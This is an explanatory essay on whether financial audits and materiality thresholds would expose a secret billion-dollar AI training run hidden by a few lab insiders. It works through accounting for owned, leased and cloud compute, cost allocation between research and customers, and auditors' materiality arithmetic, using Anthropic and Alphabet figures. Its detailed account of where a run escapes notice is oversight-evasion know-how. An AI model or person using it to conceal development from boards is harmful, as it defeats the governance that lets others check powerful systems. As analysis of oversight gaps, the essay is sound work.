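# Would financial audits, materiality thresholds and audit committees expose a hidden AI training run?

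## What does a financial audit check, and what would it mean to hide a training run from one?

In a financial audit, outside accountants examine a company's accounts and give a written opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. Investors and lenders depend on that opinion because they cannot go through the books themselves. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator Congress created in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, writes the standards for audits of listed companies. Auditors of private companies follow separate standards with much the same structure.

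Companies that develop the most capable AI models now have very large accounts to examine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). This was its biggest expense and nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Spending of that size produces contracts, invoices, approvals and budget reports that auditors, finance staff and directors work from. Would they notice if a few insiders used about a billion dollars of computing to secretly build a model?

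The word "audit" also has a newer meaning in AI policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean outside experts verifying a developer's safety and security claims, with access to things like its training processes and how it allocates computing. A financial auditor examines the accounts and has no such remit.

### Who prepares the accounts and who checks them

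Management and the finance staff record the company's transactions and prepare the accounts. Internal auditors, who are usually employees, test the company's approvals, checks and records. Accountants refer to the controls that keep the accounts reliable as "internal control over financial reporting". External auditors, who work for an independent firm, give the audit opinion. The audit committee, a group of directors, appoints the external auditor and oversees financial reporting for the board.

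The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on auditors' general responsibilities, makes management responsible for the accounts and the auditor responsible for expressing an opinion on them. The PCAOB's fraud standard, *AS 2401*, also gives management the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud, though the audit committee shares the duty of setting the tone within the company.

This arrangement works less well if someone in management runs the secret project, because that person may also supply the auditors' records or supervise the people who do. The PCAOB accepts that managers have a "unique ability to perpetrate fraud", since they can manipulate records and override controls that otherwise seem to work. But someone who controls a lab's chips, such as a head of research, may be unable to change its accounting entries, and in some versions of the scenario would not need to.

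### What the opinion covers

An auditor who finds nothing seriously wrong gives an unqualified opinion that the financial statements, taken as a whole, present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, in conformity with the accounting rules. "Taken as a whole" means that the auditor does not vouch for every entry. "Material" means, roughly, big or significant enough to change a reasonable investor's judgement. The auditor promises only reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". At larger listed companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether internal control over financial reporting is effective. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

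Auditors look for misstatements. The PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the standard on evaluating audit results, defines a misstatement as a difference between the amount, classification, presentation or disclosure of an item in the accounts and what the accounting rules require. It can come from error or fraud, depending on whether it was intentional.

To find misstatements, auditors split the accounts into the claims that management makes by issuing them. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, sorts these claims into five categories. Suppose a cloud provider bills a lab $80 million for a month's use of its chips. Under existence or occurrence, the auditor checks whether the provider supplied that capacity in that month. Completeness covers whether the lab left out any other bills. Valuation covers whether $80 million is the right amount, and rights and obligations covers whether this lab owes it. Presentation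 and disclosure covers whether the lab put the cost under the right heading, described it properly and disclosed the details the rules require.

None of these claims is about which model the chips trained. Presentation and disclosure comes closest, because the right heading can depend on how the computing was used. Computing for research belongs in research and development, while computing that answers customers' requests belongs in the cost of revenue. But once the auditor is satisfied that the $80 million went on research, the heading is the same whichever research it was.

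Better evidence would not help much to expose a hidden training run. Auditors prefer evidence from a knowledgeable outside source to evidence from inside the company, and they can write to the cloud provider to confirm the bill. The provider would truthfully reply that it had supplied the chips and that the lab owed the money.

### The scenario

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It uses many specialised chips, called accelerators, for weeks or months, and engineers measure it in accelerator-hours (one chip running for one hour). At an assumed price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour, a billion dollars buys 400 million accelerator-hours, enough to run 100,000 chips for about five and a half months.

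In the scenario, a few people with authority over a lab's computing use about a billion dollars' worth of capacity to train a model without telling the board, the finance staff or most of their colleagues. They might hide the run entirely, but it seems easier to hide only its purpose, so that the engineers who keep the chips running think they are working on something ordinary. The scenario assumes that such a small group could manage the technical work, which is open to question.

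A group hiding a training run would not have to take any money. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, a billion dollars is about a ninth of six months' computing costs. Labs also commit to much of their capacity years ahead. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. These figures are given for scale and are not evidence about Anthropic's conduct. A lab in that position owes the money before anyone decides what to run on the chips, so a hidden run might add nothing to the bill and only take chips away from other projects.

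A hidden training run matters because the few people who knew about it would control a powerful system, and nobody else could object to how they used it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of AI systems that companies use internally, discusses "undetected power concentration behind closed doors" as one of its main risks. Governance arrangements depend on the board knowing what there is to govern. For instance, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested trustees with general authority to elect a majority of the company's directors, but those directors could not act on a model they didn't know about.

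### Three cases: undisclosed use, misclassified spending, falsified records

How much an audit could help depends on what the insiders do to the books, if they do anything to them.

In the case of *undisclosed use*, the lab pays a real bill in the right amount and records it under research and development, but keeps the use secret. All five of management's claims about the bill are true. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but not a list of projects. The accounts and the auditor's opinion on them can therefore both be correct even though the total includes the hidden run.

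Even this is arguably a misstatement. US securities rules require companies to add any further material information that readers need in order not to be misled, and the PCAOB tells auditors to evaluate whether the accounts are "informative of matters that may affect their use". If a lab had stated in the notes to its accounts that the board approves every large training run, a secret run would make the note false. Without such a statement, it is hard to say which line of the accounts is wrong.

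The secret use could also be called a theft of the company's computing. Auditors do have to consider theft, but the PCAOB limits this duty to thefts that make the accounts materially wrong, and its guidance page *Fraud Risk Resources* likewise limits the duty to fraud that causes material errors or omissions. When cash is stolen, the books show money that the bank does not hold, but stolen computing creates no such mismatch because it would have been an expense whoever benefited. There is usually no missing asset to look for either, since companies generally record research costs as expenses when they arise, and a newly trained model may never appear on the balance sheet. At most, an accountant might argue that the cost should be recorded as a loss instead of as research.

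*Misclassified spending* is a real cost recorded under the wrong heading. For example, a lab might record the cost of a training run as computing for customers or as part of the cost of building a data centre. This is a misstatement, because the PCAOB's definition covers classification. If it is deliberate and its effect is material, it is also a form of fraudulent financial reporting under the fraud standard. Moving the cost from research to computing for customers lowers the lab's reported gross margin but doesn't change its total profit. Treating the cost as an asset spreads it over several years and raises this year's profit.

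The boundary is less sharp than the definition suggests. Labs can use the same chips for research and for customers, and may have to estimate how to divide the cost. The PCAOB does not ordinarily treat a reasonable estimate as a misstatement merely because the evidence best supports a somewhat different number. Costs are also often recorded under the wrong heading for innocent reasons, so finding one there does not show that a lab is hiding something.

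*Falsified records* are documents or statements that somebody knows to be untrue, such as an invoice for services no one supplied, a forged approval, or a project description invented for the auditor. A false invoice normally misstates the accounts as well, because the books then record a purchase that never took place. A forged approval can leave the accounts accurate if, for example, the chips are real and the price is correct. Even so, the PCAOB includes documents that appear altered among the matters that should make an auditor reconsider the risk of fraud. Whether a false description in the books is unlawful in itself depends partly on whether the company is listed.

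Misclassified spending and falsified records are both wrong by the auditor's own standards, but the auditor may still miss them. Audits rarely involve authenticating documents, and the PCAOB says auditors are not trained to do so. It also warns that when people collude, even an auditor who has done the work properly may accept false evidence as persuasive.

### Amount, purpose and authorisation

Someone reviewing the spending might notice its amount, its purpose, or that nobody authorized to approve it had done so. A hidden run could look odd in one of these respects and normal in the others.

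Auditors' methods are best suited to checking the *amount*. In analytical procedures, auditors compare recorded figures with what other data would lead them to expect, and investigate significant differences. They would investigate a billion-dollar increase that nobody could explain, but a hidden run that used a billion dollars of capacity the lab had already budgeted for would not appear as an increase. Any expectation will also be imprecise when a computing bill nearly quadruples in a year, as Anthropic's did.

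Finding out the *purpose* requires asking what the chips were computing and being able to check the answer. That information is in engineering records, such as logs of which jobs ran on which machines, not in the invoice. An auditor could ask the staff, but the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence for a claim in the accounts. To go further, the auditor would need the logs and someone able to interpret them.

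A lack of authorisation looks more promising, because auditors already test for it. The PCAOB's example of using inspection to test a control is checking records for evidence of authorisation. Its signs of possible fraud include unauthorised transactions, tips to the auditor, and employees with more access to systems than their duties require. But a purchase order shows only that someone approved buying the capacity. Using it for a particular model is a separate decision, and the finance department may never see a signature for it. The insiders in the scenario have authority over computing, so the approvals on file may be genuine and come from the people entitled to give them. The board does not know about the run, and a test of purchase approvals would not reveal that unless the company's rules required the board to approve the run.

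Auditors are still expected to be curious despite these limits. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, accounting staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, called it "deeply concerning" that some auditors begin with the limits of their responsibility for fraud, because the habit could weaken their scepticism. If an auditor testing something else came across a large project that two managers described in incompatible ways, and the matter bore on evidence for the accounts, the auditor would have to do enough work to resolve the inconsistency. The PCAOB also requires auditors to determine their responsibilities when they learn of possible fraud or another illegal act, though a secret training run on the company's own chips, correctly paid for and recorded, is not obviously either.

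## How does a billion dollars of computing appear in the accounts?

A lab can own the chips it trains on, lease them, or buy computing as a service from a cloud provider, and large labs often combine these. Each route has its own accounting and paperwork, but in every case most of the paperwork comes from obtaining the chips and very little from deciding what to run on them.

### Chips the company owns

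Listed companies that own an AI lab, such as Alphabet and Meta, buy many of their own chips. The company issues a purchase order, the supplier ships the servers and sends an invoice, and somebody at the data centre confirms delivery. Accountants then enter the servers in the fixed-asset register, which lists the company's equipment with its cost and the date it went into service. The purchase is capital expenditure, so the price goes onto the balance sheet as an asset. The company deducts it from profit in instalments, called depreciation, over the years it expects to use the equipment, typically five or six for servers.

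Companies normally depreciate servers by the same amount each month, whether the chips are busy or idle. A training run therefore changes neither the asset register nor the monthly charge. Busy chips use more electricity than idle ones, but the power bill covers the whole site. The run can be identified from the log kept by the software that assigns jobs to machines, but nobody needs that log to work out the total depreciation.

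### Capacity the company leases

US accounting rules require a company that leases equipment for more than a year to put the lease on its balance sheet. It records the right to use the equipment as an asset and the rent it still owes as a liability. It does this when the supplier makes the equipment available, not when the contract is signed. The records are the lease, the notice that the equipment is ready, a schedule calculating the present value of the future rent, and the rent payments.

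Anthropic has five-year leases of this kind with the chip company Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the rent at about $161.2 billion before interest. Some of the capacity came online in 2026 and more is due from 2027, so much of that rent is probably not on the balance sheet yet.

A contract for computing counts as a lease if the customer controls particular machines for the length of the contract. If the provider can freely swap the machines, the contract is usually a service. Control includes deciding what the machines are for, so a supplier that leases chips to a lab has mostly given up its say over what runs on them. The supplier invoices for the rent whatever the lab does, and the lease documents do not record individual training runs.

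### Cloud services and minimum payments

Under a cloud contract, the provider keeps the machines and bills the lab for using them. If the lab pays by the hour, a large run appears in the accounts as a higher monthly bill. The itemized bill typically lists the type of machine, the hours, the location and the customer account. Some bills also show a project name, but the customer's staff write those labels. A run with an innocuous label would still add to the total.

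Frontier labs buy much of their capacity by reserving it years ahead or promising to spend a minimum amount. A promise to pay for capacity that the provider has not yet delivered is a purchase commitment. It doesn't normally appear on the balance sheet, though companies that publish accounts disclose large ones in the notes or in management's discussion of the results. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, quotes the company as telling investors, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Anthropic's agreement with Amazon has similar terms.

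With a minimum commitment like this, a run can add nothing to the lab's recorded spending. Suppose a lab has promised to spend $12 billion with a provider this year but is on course to use only $11 billion of computing. If a few insiders use the spare capacity for a billion-dollar run, the lab still pays $12 billion. A finance manager who saw only the totals would probably be pleased that the lab had used all the computing it paid for.

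### Why a run is not a transaction

For capacity that the lab owns, leases or has reserved, the steps go roughly like this:

1. The lab signs a contract for the chips. Someone with the authority to spend the money approves it.
2. The supplier delivers. From then on the accounts show a cost every month, as depreciation, rent or a service charge.
3. A researcher submits a training job, and software assigns it to some of the chips. The lab receives nothing new from outside and owes nobody any more than it did before, so no invoice arrives and there is nothing for anyone to approve or pay.
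4. At the end of the month or quarter, finance staff divide the cost of all the chips between the purposes they served. The run affects the accounts here, as part of a percentage.

Company vans appear in the accounts the same way. The books show what a van cost and what the firm spent on fuel, but they don't list the journeys. Someone with a reason to look could find out about a particular journey from the van's tracking system, if it has one.

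Anthropic's description of its own costs fits these steps. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that it recognises the expense "as compute becomes available to us", and that its computing base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) says the company usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so the approvals may be more than a year old by the time anyone chooses what to train.

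Short-term purchases are an important exception, because they produce new contracts and invoices close to the time of use. *Anthropic swings to a $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended prospectus that Anthropic had more demand than capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. If a hidden run took chips away from other work, the lab might have to rent replacements, which would create records. But the invoice would be for the replacement chips, and the reason on the request would be a general shortage of capacity, which would be true.

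### What one large run costs

A run that uses 100,000 chips for 100 days takes 240 million accelerator-hours (100,000 × 24 × 100). At an assumed price of $4 an hour it costs $960 million, and at an assumed $2.50 it costs $600 million. Anthropic told investors that its short-term computing currently costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, so the same run could cost the lab quite different amounts depending on which chips it used.

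If the company owns the chips, the accounts would show roughly $250 million of cost for a run that would have cost $960 million to rent at $4 per chip per hour. This assumes that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and the network, and that the company depreciates it over five years. The 100,000 chips then cost $4 billion, and depreciation is $800 million a year, or about $220 million over 100 days. Electricity adds about $29 million if each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

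A "billion-dollar" training run may not appear as a billion dollars in any company's accounts. Accountants use the book cost, which can be several times smaller than the rental price if the company owns its chips. The rental price is a better measure of what the company gave up, because it could have used or rented out the chips instead.

Either figure is small beside the spending of a large public parent company. Alphabet's capital expenditure was about $91 billion in 2025, and the company told investors to expect roughly double that in 2026. A $960 million run equals about 1% of the 2025 figure, or a little under four days of spending. Depreciation is a closer comparison, because capital expenditure buys equipment that lasts for years and a run uses up only part of its life. Alphabet charged about $15 billion of depreciation in 2024, and the $250 million run would be under 2% of that.

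### Serving customers and doing research

One step in the accounting depends on what the chips were doing. An income statement separates cost of revenue, which includes serving customers, from research and development, which normally includes training.

Labs record training as a research expense under a rule that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, adopted in 1974. The FASB reasoned that when a company spends money on research, nobody can reliably tell whether the work will produce anything of value. Training fits this description fairly well, since a lab can't be sure how good a model will be until it has trained and tested it. One could argue that the final run of a well-tested recipe is closer to manufacturing a product, and separate rules let companies record some software costs as an asset, but labs have generally not treated training costs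 that way.

Expensing the cost of a model removes the finance department's main reason to keep a file on it. If a lab instead recorded each model as an asset, its accountants would need to know that the model existed, what it cost, when it was ready for use and how long it would be useful. Someone would also have to review the model's value every year.

Finance staff have to divide the cost of shared chips between research and customers, but invoices and depreciation schedules don't separate the two. Under FASB's research rule, equipment that a company buys for research but could use for something else goes on the balance sheet, and its depreciation counts as a research cost while the company uses it for research. The company therefore has to measure use by purpose, which in practice means taking or estimating the hours for each type of work from engineering records.

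This is the point in ordinary accounting where a hidden run is most likely to leave a mark, and the mark depends on what the run displaced. Imagine a lab with a computing bill of $10 billion a quarter, of which a quarter goes on customers and the rest on research. Its cost of revenue includes $2.5 billion of computing and its research expense includes $7.5 billion. Now add a secret run with a cost of $600 million:

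- If the run takes chips from other research projects, neither figure changes.
- If it takes chips from serving customers, computing in cost of revenue falls to $1.9 billion and research rises to $8.1 billion. The total is still $10 billion.
- If it takes chips from research but somebody labels it as customer work, computing in cost of revenue rises to $3.1 billion and research falls to $6.9 billion. With quarterly revenue of $17 billion, and no other cost of revenue, the lab's gross margin would drop from about 85% to 82%.

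Only the last of these is an error in the accounts. Someone might notice the second, because serving customers would seem to have become much cheaper, or sales would have suffered. The first would be the simplest for insiders who control research computing, and in that case the costs are divided correctly to the dollar.

The measurement can also be coarse. To fill in an income statement, finance staff need to know how many hours went on research, but not which model the researchers were training. A lab may well track projects in more detail to manage its budgets, but the published division doesn't require it. How far auditors test that division and whether engineers label their jobs honestly are separate questions.

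### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic's prospectus gives an unusually detailed view of these costs at a frontier lab. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' reporting in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. It spent $9.86 billion of that in the third quarter, more than the $8.95 billion it spent in the whole first half. The interim figures for 2026 are unaudited.

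A billion dollars would have been about 14% of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025, and about 10% of those costs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A run of that size makes up a smaller share of the total each year, and sudden increases in the total are now normal. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58% in the third. An outsider would have little basis for predicting next quarter's figure to within a billion dollars.

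Tom's Hardware worked out how Anthropic divided its spending on computing in the first half of 2026. About $2.38 billion went on serving customers and is recorded in cost of revenue. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. A billion-dollar run would be about a sixth of that, and the prospectus doesn't break down the spending by project. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

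Because of that omission, readers of the prospectus have to rely on the company's own measurement of how it used the chips. Few companies explain their cost allocations in much detail, so the omission is not a reason for suspicion.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's future commitments range from $320 billion to $900 billion, all from reports within about six weeks. The totals differ partly because the prospectus of 26 October 2026 left the table of contractual obligations blank (National Law Review, 2026), so reporters added up the individual deals. Anthropic filled in the table in an amendment on 2 November and updated the overall total on 10 November. The *Wall Street Journal* figure in the table below comes from a report that Mint republished.

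| Filing | Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September draft | At least $518 billion | Deals with six partners, including leases and cancellable contracts | CNA |
| 26 October | Over $475 billion | Agreements for computing capacity, without chip leases | Mint |
| 26 October | $782–807 billion | All the named deals, including estimates for those without a fixed price | Tom's Hardware |
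| 2 November | $320.0 billion | The table of contractual obligations only | National Law Review |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after 30 September | Rijo |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, updated | Observer |

Most of these figures are compatible. The September figure is the sum of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 80% of it, the same share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

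The *Wall Street Journal*'s $475 billion matches the sum of six contracts for computing capacity in the October filing. The contracts are with SpaceXAI (the later name for Musk's company), Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. Tom's Hardware started from the same six contracts and added the Broadcom leases, the AMD deal and a further $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips.

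The November total is harder to match because it leaves out deals without a fixed price, which National Law Review puts at another $150–175 billion. Without those deals, the contracts that Tom's Hardware listed come to about $637 billion, some $258 billion less than the November total. A larger commitment to Google, now $121.3 billion, explains only $7 billion of the gap. The rest is probably contracts that Anthropic signed in October or had mentioned without describing.

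The $320.0 billion in the obligations table includes $313.8 billion of purchase commitments, up from about $55 billion at the end of 2025. National Law Review at one point gives $320 billion for the purchase commitments alone, which seems to be a rounded figure. The remaining roughly $575 billion of the November total probably consists of leases that have not started and deals signed after the end of September. That would fit lease accounting, which keeps leases off the balance sheet until the supplier makes the equipment available.

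How firm these promises are matters more here than their exact total. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic would spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Other deals are less firm. For example, once the initial periods end in early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end their contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor newsletter and a weaker source, relays an estimate that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion either can be terminated by Anthropic or its partners or depends on conditions such as suppliers finding finance. Even if that estimate is right, about three quarters of the total is not subject to such terms.

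Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027. A billion dollars is about 1.4% of that.

### What outsiders can read about public parents

A listed company's accounts show its total capital expenditure, depreciation, research expense and cost of revenue. How much they show about AI depends on how the company divides its business for reporting. Alphabet reports results for Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures. It separately reports "Alphabet-level activities", which include the cost of shared AI research and of developing its general AI models. That line showed a loss of about $10.5 billion in 2024.

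A billion-dollar run would be roughly a tenth of that loss, but the line also includes corporate costs such as legal and finance staff, and sometimes the costs of layoffs and surplus offices. AI work that belongs to a particular business is reported elsewhere. If the line grew by a billion dollars, an outside analyst couldn't tell whether the cause was a secret model, a well-known model or severance pay. Meta has no equivalent line, and most of its AI spending falls within the segment that contains Facebook and Instagram.

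Since their annual reports for 2024, listed companies have also had to disclose the main expenses of each segment, but only those they regularly report to the chief executive or whoever allocates resources. If insiders include a cost in general research in the internal reports, it will be included there in the published ones too.

Another FASB rule takes effect with annual reports for 2027, which most companies will publish in early 2028. Public companies will have to break down each main expense line in a note, showing how much of it was employee pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and purchases of inventory. They can describe much of the remainder in words. The rule will also cover Anthropic, which joined Nasdaq in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

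Readers will probably learn more from the new breakdown about companies that own their chips. They will see how much depreciation Alphabet includes in research and development. This is a rough guide to the cost of the machines its researchers use, though it also covers their other equipment and buildings. A lab that rents chips from cloud providers records no depreciation on them. Its rental bills will mostly fall into the remainder, along with software subscriptions and consultants' fees.

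Private labs don't publish these accounts unless they choose to or are preparing to list. Outsiders can sometimes learn a little from the accounts of the labs' listed suppliers and investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites a credit facility for Anthropic, disclosed in Amazon's quarterly report, that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing. A reader of the quarterly report could estimate when the chips arrived, but Amazon has no reason to tell its shareholders what Anthropic then did with them.

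## Is a billion dollars large enough for auditors to look for?

Whether a billion dollars is large enough depends on the company. Auditors set a threshold for each client, called materiality, and plan their tests to find misstatements above it. By the usual rules of thumb, a billion dollars is many times the threshold for a lab of Anthropic's size in 2025, but only a fraction of the threshold for Alphabet.

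The materiality threshold applies to the size of the error, not the size of the transaction. If a lab owes $1 billion for computing and records $1 billion, the misstatement is zero. If it records $990 million, the misstatement is $10 million. Auditors look harder at larger bills only because a larger bill leaves room for a larger error.

### How auditors set the threshold

US auditors start from the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. The PCAOB's *AS 2105*, the US standard on materiality, requires auditors to turn this test into a specific dollar amount before they plan their work. It mentions the company's earnings and "other relevant factors", but gives no percentages.

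Auditors in many other countries follow an international standard, ISA 320. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates audits in the UK, publishes a British edition, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025) describes the arithmetic in more detail. Here is roughly how it goes for an imaginary company with a pre-tax profit of $2 billion:

1. The auditor picks a benchmark. Pre-tax profit is a common choice for a company that aims to make one. If profit swings a lot from year to year, revenue or gross profit may suit better.
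2. The auditor takes a percentage of the benchmark, by custom about 5% of pre-tax profit or 0.5% to 1% of revenue. In this example, 5% gives an overall materiality of $100 million.
3. The auditor sets a lower figure for testing individual accounts. The international standard calls it performance materiality, and the PCAOB calls it tolerable misstatement. Ciferi, a guide by an audit practitioner, gives 50% to 75% of overall materiality as typical, which is $50 million to $75 million here.
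4. The auditor chooses a floor below which errors are "clearly trivial" and nobody needs to add them up. About 5% of overall materiality is a common choice, or $5 million here.

Auditors need the lower figure for individual accounts because small errors add up and some may go undetected. Five errors of $30 million would each fall under the $100 million threshold, but together they come to $150 million. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the misstatements they found in earlier years, so a company with a record of misstatements should get a lower figure and more testing.

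The 5% custom has little official standing. The FASB considered setting numerical thresholds but decided against a formula. It had one study showing that auditors disagreed about materiality and another suggesting that many used 5% to 10% of net income. The SEC's accounting staff accept 5% as a first step in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), but write that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

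Percentages of revenue also vary. The FRC gives 1% of revenue or expenses as an example for a not-for-profit organisation, while Audit Assistant, an audit software company, puts the common range for the same sector at 0.5% to 3%. Neither is a good guide to an AI lab, so the calculations below use the customary 0.5% to 1%.

US auditors do not publish their thresholds, although auditors of large listed companies in the UK do. The figures for Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore only illustrate what the rules of thumb would give, and the real thresholds could be quite different.

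### Alphabet

Alphabet had revenue of $402.8 billion and net income (profit after tax) of $132.2 billion in 2025, according to Verdict. Assuming tax took about 17% of its profit, Alphabet earned about $159 billion before tax, and 5% of that is about $8 billion.

A billion-dollar error would be an eighth of this threshold and well below the $4 billion to $6 billion figure for testing individual accounts. To bring overall materiality down to $1 billion, the auditor would have to use about 0.6% of pre-tax profit instead of 5%. Auditors can use less than 5%, and doing so would be reasonable for a company this large, but 0.6% would be a big reduction.

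Setting the threshold at 0.5% to 1% of revenue gives a lower figure, $2 billion to $4 billion for Alphabet. If the auditor made the most cautious choice at each step, using 0.5% of revenue and then half of that for testing, it would look for errors of about $1 billion.

Even then, the error would probably be much smaller than the run's rental price. A run that would cost $960 million on rented chips has a book cost of about $250 million on chips that the company owns and depreciates over five years. Alphabet generally depreciates its servers over six years, which lowers the figure to about $210 million. If someone recorded all of that under the wrong heading, the misstatement would be less than 3% of an $8 billion threshold, and below a "clearly trivial" floor of 5%, or $400 million.

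Suppose instead that Alphabet rented a billion dollars of outside capacity for the run, and someone wrongly recorded the cost as equipment with a six-year life. The accounts would count only a sixth of the cost as an expense in the first year, so reported profit would be about $830 million too high, which is still only about a tenth of the threshold.

The threshold may be higher for 2026. Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026) reports that Alphabet's net income for the first nine months was $200.9 billion, and 5% of that is already more than $10 billion. Much of this income probably came from investment gains, because it was 56% of revenue, while operating income in the third quarter was only 32% of revenue.

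Investment gains and losses can change the benchmark substantially for reasons unrelated to the company's operations. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports a net loss of $8.66 billion on equity securities in the third quarter, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. Operating income rose 30% over the same period. The swing in investment results would change a 5% threshold by about $970 million, roughly the rental price of the hidden run.

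The FRC suggests using a "normalized" profit when something exceptional has distorted the year, but this would probably not bring Alphabet's threshold close to a billion dollars. Four quarters of operating income at the latest rate would be about $162 billion, and 5% of that is again about $8 billion.

### Anthropic

For Anthropic, the answer depends heavily on which benchmark auditors use. In 2025 the company had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to Financial Express. Its net loss was almost $42 billion, but The Indian Express reports that roughly $34 billion of this was an accounting charge for financing instruments that could convert into shares.

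Oddly, this charge grows when the company does well. Investors had lent Anthropic money in exchange for notes they could swap for shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) attributes most of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 to the same cause.

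The table shows the thresholds these figures would give. It also includes OpenAI, whose 2025 accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron rather than an official filing. According to capefearadvisors, OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion. It lost $20.92 billion on its operations, and its net loss came to $60.4 billion.

| Benchmark | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
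|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1% of revenue | $23–46 million | $81–163 million | $65–131 million |
| 5% of operating loss | $403 million | $35 million | $1.05 billion |
| 5% of net loss | about $2.1 billion | about $4.0 billion | about $3.0 billion |

In Anthropic's 2025 accounts, a billion-dollar error would be 22 to 43 times the materiality threshold if the auditor based the threshold on revenue, about two and a half times the threshold if the auditor used the operating loss, and less than half the threshold if the auditor used the net loss.

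An auditor would have good reasons not to base materiality on the net loss. The FRC advises auditors to consider what readers of the accounts focus on, where the company is in its life cycle, and how volatile the benchmark is. Investors in a fast-growing lab care more about revenue and computing costs than about the accounting value of its notes. Without the exceptional $34 billion, the net loss would be about $8 billion, which is close to the operating loss.

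The operating loss isn't a very sensible benchmark either. The more money a company lost, the larger the errors its auditor would accept, and as the company approached break-even, the threshold would shrink towards zero. Anthropic's operating loss fell to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and the company made a small operating profit in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. If the auditor set the threshold at five per cent of a figure near zero, it would have to look for errors too small to matter to investors.

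Revenue or total expenses seems the most likely benchmark for materiality. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, and 0.5% to 1% of that is $63 million to $127 million. A billion-dollar error would be at least about eight times as large as any threshold based on revenue or expenses, so an auditor would find it hard to justify missing one in the 2025 accounts.

This margin is shrinking as the company grows. Anthropic had $16.29 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and thezvi gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. That is about $33 billion in nine months, which puts the threshold at $165 million to $331 million. A billion dollars is three to six times that. At $100 billion of revenue, 1% would be a billion dollars. A run of a given cost therefore matters less to the auditor as revenue grows, whatever the model can do.

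Growth also makes the threshold harder to set. Auditors plan much of their work before the year ends, using forecasts, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025. The PCAOB requires auditors to reconsider the threshold if the actual figures differ greatly from the forecasts. If the new threshold is lower, they must also reconsider their testing.

### When a small misstatement is still material

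An auditor can't dismiss a misstatement just because it is under the threshold. SEC staff wrote Bulletin 99 to discourage companies and auditors from treating 5% as a safe harbour. The bulletin is a staff interpretation, not a formal rule, but it is the main US guidance on the subject. Under it, companies and auditors have to consider the circumstances of a misstatement as well as its size.

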